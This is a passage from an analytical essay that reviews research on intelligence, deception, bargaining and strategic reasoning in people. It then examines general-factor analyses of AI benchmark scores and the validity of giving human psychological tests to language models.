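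In another game, Fe and colleagues tested whether children respond to intentions. One child chose how to divide ten tokens, and the other could then give one back. In the first version, the divider could keep eight tokens or split them evenly, so an even split was generous. In the second, the divider could keep two or split them evenly, so an even split was selfish. A child who understands intentions and likes to return favours should give a token back after an even split more often in the first version, even though the child receives five tokens in both.

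Among the 207 children who received an even split, an increase of one standard deviation in theory of mind increased the difference between the two versions by 14 percentage points, while the same increase in cognitive ability added less than 1 point. Cognitive ability may still matter, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from about −11 to +13 points. The task also involved returning a favour rather than beating an opponent. Still, the result suggests that reading another person's motives can depend on an ability that Raven's matrices hardly measure.

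Among adults, intelligence also predicts deeper reasoning in a more complicated game. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) analysed 394 students who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in that round by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After every round there is a 75% chance of another, so a player who defects may face retaliation. The students chose a complete strategy before each match, such as cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. In the first and last matches, they also stated which strategies they expected others to choose.

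Among students whose choices and beliefs fitted either level 1 or level 2 but not both, one standard deviation of cognitive ability raised the chance of being at level 2 by 9 percentage points. Experience had a larger effect, raising the chance by 22 points between the first match and the 25th. A personality score for manipulativeness made almost no difference. These results cover only part of the sample, because just 35% of students in the first match and 40% in the last fitted exactly one of the two levels.

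### Does strategic skill carry over between games?

If there is a general strategic ability, people who reason deeply in one game should also tend to do so in others. Georganas and colleagues tested this with 116 people and ten games. Four were undercutting games, similar to the children's token game, and six were two-player guessing games in which each player tries to get close to a given multiple of the other's guess. They estimated each person's level of reasoning and checked how often it stayed the same across games.

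| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Between two undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Between two guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| Between the two families | 27% | 29% |

People's levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games but barely stable across the guessing games, and their levels in one family of games were unrelated to their levels in the other. Short quizzes, including one on memory and one with questions that invite a hasty wrong answer, also mostly did not predict people's levels.

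Poor measurement may be part of the problem. Only 14% of choices in the guessing games exactly matched the prediction for any level above 0, so the researchers had to estimate most levels from choices that fitted none of them exactly. Some of the 116 people may have been confused, since 49% of choices were exact matches in an earlier experiment that used the same kind of game but had longer instructions and a test of understanding. Georganas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chong and colleagues with 22 games of one type, in which people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variance in the second half, a correlation of about 0.61.

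A player's level is also an imperfect measure of ability, since it partly reflects what the player believes about the opponent. A strong reasoner who expects a naive opponent should choose the level-1 move. The evidence therefore supports a fairly stable way of reasoning within one type of game, but not yet a general strategic ability like the general factor among mental tests. This means one can't safely predict success in a new kind of contest from success in an old one.

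### Lying and detecting lies

Most people are poor at detecting lies. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) summarises a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of nearly 24,500 judgements, in which the average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. People correctly identify roughly 65% of true statements but only about 40% of lies, probably because they tend to believe what they hear.

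It is unclear whether some people are consistently better at this than others. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on the question. In the first, 123 students in Sydney who didn't speak fluent German judged 12 recordings of people speaking German. In the second, 117 German speakers judged a longer set. The table compares the reliability of the judges' accuracy with the reliability of the speakers' detectability. A speaker's detectability is the percentage of judges who were right about them. The first row comes from another meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which covers 247 samples.

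| | Judges' accuracy | Speakers' detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Students in Sydney | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| German speakers | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A true correlation of 0.5 between lie detection and intelligence would appear as about 0.18 if the lie detection test had a reliability of 0.15, and as 0.08 if it had a reliability of 0.03. Law and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two among the students, but a test this noisy could hardly have detected one. If a stable ability exists, 12 recordings are far too few to measure it. Raising the reliability from 0.15 to 0.7 would take about 160 recordings of the same kind.

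The high figures for speakers show that judges agreed about which recordings seemed honest. More than a hundred people judged each recording, so their individual errors averaged out. The figures are not evidence of a stable skill at lying, because most of the students' speakers appeared in only one recording. Someone with an honest manner is easy to judge correctly when telling the truth and hard to catch when lying, so researchers need several truths and several lies from each person to measure skill at lying.

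Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can’t kid a kidder*, collected both from 51 adults in groups of five or six. The participants first recorded their real opinions on topics such as banning smoking in public places. They then took turns defending either their real opinion or the opposite for about 20 seconds, while the others judged whether they meant it. The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

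Average accuracy was again 54%. People who were better at detecting lies also told lies that were harder to detect, with a correlation of 0.35. In a sample of this size, the 95% interval is about 0.08 to 0.57. The relationship may have appeared here because each person judged at least 40 statements. Shorter tests show hardly any differences between judges.

Neither skill correlated significantly with IQ, but only 31 of the participants took the intelligence test. All the IQ correlations were below 0.184, and in a sample that small, a correlation of 0.184 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.50. Wright and colleagues concluded that differences in deceptive skill are not a consequence of IQ, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion.

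A later study partly replicated the link between lying and detecting lies. Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*, reports that Turi and colleagues used the same task with 60 members of the public and 80 inmates of a maximum-security prison. The two skills were related among the public, though not strongly, and were not significantly related among the prisoners. The prisoners were also less accurate at detecting lies, despite presumably having had more practice. A single general skill at deception should have produced a relationship in both groups, so the relationship may depend on the setting.

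A much larger study did find a link between intelligence and success at lying. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) asked 400 Polish adults for four statements each on controversial topics: one spoken truth, one spoken lie, one written truth and one written lie. Three people read each statement, with the spoken ones transcribed, and decided whether it was true. Fluid intelligence explained about 3% of the variance in how many readers believed the spoken lies (a correlation of about 0.17), but did not explain a significant share for the written lies.

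Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think that intelligence matters more when people have no time to prepare. This is plausible, but they analysed spoken and written lies separately and didn't test whether the relationship with intelligence differed between them. Alternatively, intelligent people may be more believable in general. Readers put more trust in longer, more abstract and more complex statements, and these qualities could make someone convincing without any special talent for deception.

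The correlation of 0.17 probably understates the true relationship, because a score based on three yes-or-no verdicts is coarse. If that score had a reliability of 0.3 and the intelligence test had one of 0.9, the true correlation would be about 0.33. Adding tests of working memory, task switching and verbal fluency did not improve the prediction. This is some evidence against process overlap theory if lying relies heavily on executive functions, although the researchers used only a few short tasks.

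According to Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues, Michels and colleagues (2020) found no relationship between intelligence and the ability to lie. They asked 55 people to tell three stories about their lives, one of them invented, and counted how many raters failed to pick out the invention. This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because if the observable correlation were 0.17, a study of 55 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The Polish study deserves more weight because it is larger, and it suggests that intelligence gives people a modest advantage in at least some kinds of lying.

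### Bargaining

Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted how negotiations turned out in a meta-analysis by Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*. The effects were stronger in field data than in the laboratory, possibly because laboratory studies often rely on a single short negotiation, which gives a noisy score. Researchers had long thought that differences between people hardly affect negotiations, a view that Sharma and colleagues traced to an early review with limited data.

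*Sense and sensibility* (2018), by contrast, reports that general mental ability was unrelated to the outcome of a simulated negotiation between an employee and a recruiter. People who were better at recognising emotions achieved higher combined gains with their partners. Their partners also gained more individually and found them more cooperative and likeable.

Such results are hard to interpret because a negotiator can do well either by finding a trade that helps both sides or by gaining at the other side's expense. Suppose a recruiter and a candidate must agree on a salary and a start date. For the candidate, getting their way is worth 80 points on salary and 20 on the date. For the recruiter, these values are reversed. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If the candidate gets the salary and the recruiter gets the date, each gets 80. A candidate who finds this trade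 has negotiated skillfully without beating the recruiter. Another candidate might get 60 points and leave the recruiter with 40, which beats the recruiter but earns the candidate fewer points than the trade would.

Adversarial ability is about the second kind of success. In *Sense and sensibility*, recognising emotions seems to have helped people more as partners than as opponents. The meta-analysis combined several outcomes, including joint gains and each side's satisfaction. It is good evidence that intelligence helps in negotiation generally, and a single study that found no effect doesn't outweigh it. But a correlation with joint gains would not show that intelligent people can force a worse deal on someone who resists.

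### Manipulative personalities

Two meta-analyses examined whether manipulative people are more intelligent than average, as one might expect if intelligence makes people better at manipulation. They looked at three traits known together as the dark triad: Machiavellianism (a calculating, manipulative attitude to others), narcissism (a sense of superiority) and psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people and found average correlations with general mental ability between −0.05 and 0.03.

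*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reached the same conclusion from 143 studies, apart from a small negative correlation for one component of psychopathy. It had 192 results for psychopathy but only 15 for each of the other two traits.

These findings concern disposition more than ability. The questionnaires measure whether people approve of manipulation or say they engage in it, using statements such as "It is wise to flatter important people." There is little evidence that people with these traits are better at deception. Michels and colleagues found no relationship between the dark triad and success at lying. In the prison study that Dolan describes, inmates with higher scores for deceitfulness and callousness were worse at detecting lies.

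The two meta-analyses therefore suggest that intelligent people are no more inclined to manipulate others, but they don't show that intelligence is useless for manipulation. The finding about inclination also depends on participants answering honestly. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite a study by Pauls and Crost in which people with high intelligence were better at faking personality questionnaires to match what an employer wanted. Volunteers in anonymous research have less reason to fake than job applicants do, but some intelligent manipulators may still have hidden their tendency to manipulate.

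## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

The fourth step of the inference from people to machines is the claim that AI benchmark scores correlate positively and that one factor summarises much of what they share. Researchers test this with the kind of table psychologists use, but with AI models instead of people in the rows and benchmarks instead of tests in the columns. They calculate components and loadings in the same way.

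The models in the rows are a much odder population, though. As Krakauer points out, developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so old models do badly on everything and new ones do well. Developers also train on overlapping internet text, and they know the benchmarks in advance and work to raise their scores on them. Many models are near-copies of each other, since anyone can take a published model, train it a little further and release it under a new name. The tables also have large gaps, because developers stop reporting a benchmark once most models score close to 100%.

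### Three factors or one?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors that together explained 82% of the variance: comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (mainly mathematics and abstract patterns), and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

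A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reported a strong general factor. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates and kept 591. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Below the general factor, they had expected four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, but found only one, a mixture of reading and specialised knowledge.

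The two studies differ more in how they summarise the data than in the data themselves. The average correlation of 0.56 among Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks implies, by the eigenvalue formula, that the first principal component explains at least 58% of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, the minimum is 75%. Both datasets therefore contain a large general component. Burnell and colleagues divided theirs among three factors, which correlate with each other at 0.22 to 0.51. They could have placed a general factor above the three, as Thurstone eventually did with his seven.

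The choice of tests also matters. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and some were almost interchangeable, with three composites of specialised knowledge correlating at 0.98 or 0.99. Because Burnell and colleagues included several tasks of pure next-word prediction, they could detect that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

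In both analyses, the model was hard to fit to the data. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a fit index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Ilić and Gignac's model fitted acceptably only after they added a second factor and three links between pairs of tests.

The average correlation of 0.73 between AI tests is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 reported for people, partly because AI tests are less noisy. The median reliability of the 12 AI tests was 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for the parts of a human intelligence test. Correcting for noise with Spearman's formula gives true correlations of about 0.75 for models and 0.6 for people, so noise explains nearly half of the gap. The narrow range of tests probably explains some of the rest.

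Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac's definition of intelligence requires tasks that are new to the test taker, but when a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data may include questions like those in the benchmarks. If the factor is mostly achievement, a high score on it is less reason to expect a model to succeed in a contest unlike anything in its training data.

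### How much is due to size?

One easily measured cause of the general factor in AI is a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A model with more parameters can learn more complicated patterns. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, higher than the correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between sets, which compares the models' order rather than their exact scores, was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed what size could predict. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the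 tests shared. In his preferred statistical model, which included size and an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%.

However, the factor also divided when Kearns used the S-shaped relationship without size, with the two largest factors explaining 41% and 37%, so taking account of size did not cause the division. The correlation of 0.48 that remains after accounting for size is also about as high as the correlation between human tests. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold in his data, but not most of it. Even if size explained all of it, the general factor would still be real, and size would be a cause of it. Psychologists who believe in a common cause have been looking for a similar one in the brain for a century.

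### Results from newer models

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed 156 models on ten current benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every loading was high, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. By the product rule, these loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75.

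Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other") and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Mathematics scores therefore predict coding scores almost as well as one coding test predicts another. The three named categories resemble Bryan and Mayer's thing-centred abilities, and the comparison has no equivalent of their people-centred ones.

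Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker general factor from a principal component analysis of a wider set of benchmarks. The first component explains about half the variance, and all the weights listed for it are positive. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and missing scores were estimated from similar models. The first component's share is lower partly because the analysis includes more benchmarks, and models' relative performance also varies more across a more diverse set.

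The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer over many steps, and relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was at the other end. Principal component analysis makes the second component uncorrelated with the first, so Claudiness measures a model's relative strengths and weaknesses rather than its overall level.

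In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI fitted a version of its capabilities index with four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicted missing scores better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and repeated runs produced the same axes only after the researchers assumed, among other things, that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. They also included groups of people, who find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, whereas many models show the reverse pattern. Some of the extra structure may therefore reflect differences between people and machines rather than among machines.

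### The Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons

A simple average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because GPT-2 and GPT-6 have hardly any informative tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which solves this problem by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

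expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a steepness of 4, GPT-4 should score 17% and GPT-5 should score 93%. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

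The method assumes that capability is a single number, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case", but the assumption still works fairly well. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and it explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors show some pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on a test that uses images.

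The index also correlates closely with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.92. Single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have, even though METR's tasks also come largely from software engineering.

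This is good evidence that the index and the time horizon measure much the same thing across the whole history of language models, but much weaker evidence that they do so among today's leading models. If a group of models varied only a quarter as much in capability and the errors stayed the same size, the explained variance would fall to a sixteenth, from 0.85 to 0.053, while the unexplained variance would stay at 0.15. Capability would then explain only 26% of the variance in time horizon. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its correlations, since models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

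When Epoch AI launched the index, each 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 and had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 would imply 3.2 more doublings, or a horizon of about 21 hours. This is about half the work week Faisal reported from METR's November update, which is reasonably close given how imprecise the longest horizons are.

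### Removing the time trend

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone produces correlations between their benchmark scores. Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise with release date, which explains 60% of the variance in each, and the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Their scores would still correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. Human studies have no close equivalent of this problem, because the people in a sample aren't successively improved versions of one another.

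Krakauer's five benchmarks were MMLU, GPQA Diamond, school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming problems (HumanEval). Nineteen models had scores on all five, and the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. To remove the time trend, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line, which measures how good or bad the model was for its time.

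The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. All ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71. Models that were strong in arithmetic for their time also tended to be strong in science and programming for their time, so the general factor doesn't just reflect AI progress over time.

The 77% still does not measure an inner general ability. Models released in the same month can differ enormously in size and in how much their developers spent on them, and removing the date leaves those differences in place. A straight line also misses any speeding up or slowing down of progress, which would affect several benchmarks at once.

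### Is the general factor getting weaker?

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to the "rise and fall" of the general factor. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis in each group. He left out GPQA Diamond and used four benchmarks so that more models had complete scores.

| Release date | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
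| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The drop to 64% is based on only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain more than 50% of the variance on average even if the scores were random and unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that this group has too few models for a statistical test.

Krakauer's comparison of the two middle periods is better. Across all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Each period is short, so a time trend can't explain much of the fall. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to use different designs and to train some models for step-by-step reasoning.

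Seven models is still a very small sample. The two percentages correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks and seven models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, and the interval around 0.71 includes zero. Averaging the ten correlations reduces this uncertainty less than averaging ten independent ones would, because all ten come from the same seven models.

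The weaker correlations could also be a ceiling effect. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so many models were approaching the maximum on the easier benchmarks. When nearly all models get full marks, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and correlations fall. Psychologists had the same problem when they tested whether g matters less among able people. A weaker general factor among the best AI models is plausible, but Krakauer's data don't establish it.

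### Does the factor hide specialisation?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor conceals trade-offs, with models gaining one ability at the expense of another. When he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24.

A negative average is almost unavoidable. Suppose k benchmarks have equal weights on the first component. Removing the component then amounts to subtracting each model's own average from each of its standardised scores. What is left for each model adds up to zero, so the variance of that sum is also zero. If v is the remaining variance of each benchmark and c is the average covariance between two of them, then

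k × v + k(k − 1) × c = 0

and the average correlation is

c / v = −1 / (k − 1)

For five benchmarks, the formula gives −0.25. Krakauer's weights ranged from 0.44 to 0.46, and exactly equal weights would be 0.447, so the formula should hold closely. His average of −0.24 is close to what five such benchmarks would give whether or not the models were specialised. Similarly, if we measure a pupil's marks against the pupil's own average, a history mark above that average means at least one other mark is below it.

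The individual correlations are more informative than their average. After the removal of the general factor, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. With 19 models, the 95% interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.19 to 0.82, well above −0.25. So there is some structure beyond the general factor, which Krakauer interprets as one group of reasoning tests and another of routine execution.

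But MATH and GPQA Diamond are also harder than the other two. Models improved on the easy tests first and the hard tests later, which would produce the same two groups even if all four tests required the same skill. The groups aren't very stable either. After the removal, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in the earlier set of seven models and 0.13 in the later set. Claudiness is better evidence of specialisation, because it matches what one developer was openly trying to achieve.

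### One deep ability or many trained ones

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that must be improved separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models with many abilities and developers pay to improve all of them. Similarly, children of rich parents might do well in both piano and tennis because their parents pay for lessons in both.

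The deep and contingent worlds produce roughly the same benchmark correlations, so factor analysis can't distinguish them. They differ only in what happens to abilities that developers haven't tried to improve. In the deep world, a model that got better at programming would also get better at negotiation without any training in it, whereas in the contingent world it would do so only if a developer had some reason to teach it negotiation.

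The best evidence for the deep view comes from the early history of language models. Models trained only to predict the next word of largely unselected web text overtook specialised systems at a wide range of language tasks. Adding parameters also seems to raise scores on most benchmarks at once, which supports the same view. But web text contains examples of an enormous number of tasks, so this history shows that one method can teach many skills together, not that a skill will appear without relevant examples.

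One example suggesting that the general factor is contingent is AlphaGo, which became superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. It is a rather weak comparison for today's models, which start from much broader training. Claudiness is a more relevant example. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long computer tasks, and its models became excellent at these without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this only weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Much of that spending would be hard to explain if any improvement also raised general ability, though a developer might also buy specialised data hoping for wider benefits.

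Both views could be partly right. The deep part may be that a larger model learns everything in its training data better, and the contingent part that the choice of data determines which skills benefit. Burnell and colleagues' results suggest something similar. Larger models scored higher on all three factors, but instruction training was associated with better reasoning and worse next-word prediction.

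Epoch AI suggests testing a skill that developers have not trained for and checking whether it follows the general dimension. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contained. Even bluffing and bargaining may have been learned from examples, because the internet is full of poker advice, sales manuals and arguments.

### Benchmarks without opponents

None of the benchmarks named in these analyses tests a model against an opponent who adapts to what it does. The table lists what each analysis covered and its task that comes closest to dealing with another party.

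| Analysis | Main content | Closest to dealing with another party |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Questions on texts, summaries, reasoning, next-word prediction | Recognising abusive comments |
| Ilić and Gignac | Exam questions, arithmetic, common sense | Questions about business ethics |
| Kearns | Short puzzles in logic and language | Detecting sarcasm |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Science, mathematics, coding, long documents | Helping a simulated customer |
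| Epoch AI | Mathematics, coding, computer use, images and video | Video games |
| Krakauer | Exam questions, mathematics, short programs | None |

The customer-service test, τ-Bench, is the most relevant. The model has to help a simulated customer while following a company's rules, which may forbid what the customer wants. The test had a loading of 0.82 in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, the second lowest of the ten but still high. This suggests that the ability to converse with another party is related to the general factor. However, most of the difficulty is in following rules and using the company's software correctly, and the customer gains nothing from outwitting the model. Web of Lies, one of Kearns's puzzles, is a logic problem about who is telling the truth, and nobody tries to deceive the model.

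Epoch AI's index also excludes the Elo-style ratings that contests usually produce, because it includes only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1 and Elo-style ratings have no fixed maximum. A win rate against a fixed set of opponents would qualify. Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity, an adversarial field, but in hacking benchmarks the model typically has to break into a fixed system that no one is defending at the time.

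Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the general index despite being very capable in its own field. A system trained mainly to manipulate people could therefore score low too. As with the human test batteries, a general factor calculated without contests doesn't measure how well the top scorers bargain or deceive.

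## Giving human intelligence and social tests to AI systems

Because the standard benchmarks don't involve other people, researchers have also given AI models tests that psychologists wrote for humans, including tests of social and emotional skill. The scores are easy to compare with human averages. But the evidence that these tests measure what their names suggest comes from testing people, and a model may reach the same answers in a different way.

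### Memorised answers, wording and test conditions

Psychologists keep the questions in commercial intelligence tests secret because someone who has already seen the answers can score well from memory. Language models' training data may include many test questions and their answers. Rewording the questions is one way to check whether a model is relying on memorized answers. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores, although neither change makes the problem harder for a person.

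The answer format also affects scores. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models 200 text versions of Raven's matrices, once with eight answers to choose from and once with a blank to fill in. Without the choices, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast from 69% to 55.5%, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%, moving from last of the three to first. With 200 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so GPT-5's lead in the fill-in format may be chance, but Claude's fall is too large to be chance. Groups of nine people scored about the same in both formats, 43% and 44%.

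Even the software around a model can determine the result. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model explores an unfamiliar environment and has to work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The standard setup is fairer for comparing developers, but the higher score is more relevant for predicting how Astra would do against a human opponent, since anyone using it seriously would let it keep its reasoning.

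### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. To check it, they extend the one-factor equation with a starting value for each test:

score on test i = starting value of test i + loading of test i × ability + remainder

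They fit this model to both groups at once and add restrictions one at a time:

1. The same tests belong to the same factors in both groups.
2. Each test has the same loading in both groups, so extra ability raises scores equally.
3. Each test has the same starting value, so people of equal ability get equal scores on average.

If a restriction makes the fit clearly worse, invariance fails at that step. A common rule of thumb is that a drop of more than 0.01 on a fit index where 1 is perfect counts as clearly worse.

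Suppose native speakers and recent immigrants take an English vocabulary test meant to measure verbal reasoning. Native speakers of average reasoning ability score 20 and immigrants of the same ability score 12, so the groups have different starting values. Their loadings are equal, because one standard deviation of ability adds 10 points in both groups. An immigrant who scores 20 is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above average in reasoning, while a native speaker with the same score is average. The test still ranks immigrants correctly against each other.

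Different loadings would weaken the inference from people to machines more. We can infer something about a person's other abilities from a high score on Raven's matrices because the test loads highly on g in people. If it loaded weakly on g among models, a model could solve every puzzle and we would learn little about its other abilities. Checking this properly would require many people and many models to answer the same questions, but most studies compare a handful of models with a human average. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper, treats it as an open question whether adapted test items measure the same property in machines as in people, and notes that research on people can't settle it.

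Haznitrama and colleagues report results suggesting that invariance often fails. People solved 81% of Raven's puzzles in pictures but fewer than half in text. Models scored higher on text than on pictures, and the best models matched or beat people on the text version. If both versions measured one ability in the same way, whichever group did better on one should usually have done better on the other. The comparison is rough because the 81% figure comes from an earlier study and the two versions used different puzzles.

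Their test of working memory shows more clearly how one task can make different demands on people and models. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for pointless moves, such as reopening a box already found empty. People scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version, and about 0.98 across all versions when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Low scores therefore reflected forgetting in people and, at least for GPT-5, trouble reading pictures. Only 11 people took part, but the change in GPT-5's score doesn't depend on them.

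### Theory-of-mind tests

The classic test of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested models on 40 new tasks of this kind. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies.

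Ullman (2023), in *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks*, made small changes to theory-of-mind stories. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that a person looking at it would expect chocolate, apparently because it had learned how these stories usually go. GPT-4's success on Kosinski's true-belief versions makes this a weaker objection to later models, though testers can always look for new alterations.

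Rewording a question can also reveal an ability that the original wording hid. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker gives offence without knowing it. It often answered that the story didn't state whether the speaker knew. It did much better when the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, which showed that the low score had reflected its caution about drawing conclusions.

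### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests about understanding and managing emotions. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81%, compared with a human average of 56% in the tests' original studies. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well score too close to full marks for these tests to separate them.

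One of the five was the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, whose correct answers come from a psychological theory. A model that had learned the theory could answer correctly, as a psychology student might, even if it were bad at noticing how a real person felt. Memorisation of the questions is a less convincing explanation for correct answers. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test, and 467 people took the old and new versions across five studies. The two versions were equally difficult, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46. If each version had a reliability of 0.65, the true correlation would be about 0.71. ChatGPT-4 had evidently learned enough about how such questions work to write usable new ones.

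So I accept that these models have a great deal of the knowledge about emotions that the tests measure. But we can't infer that they have all the other abilities that people with high scores usually have.

### From choosing a reply to holding a conversation

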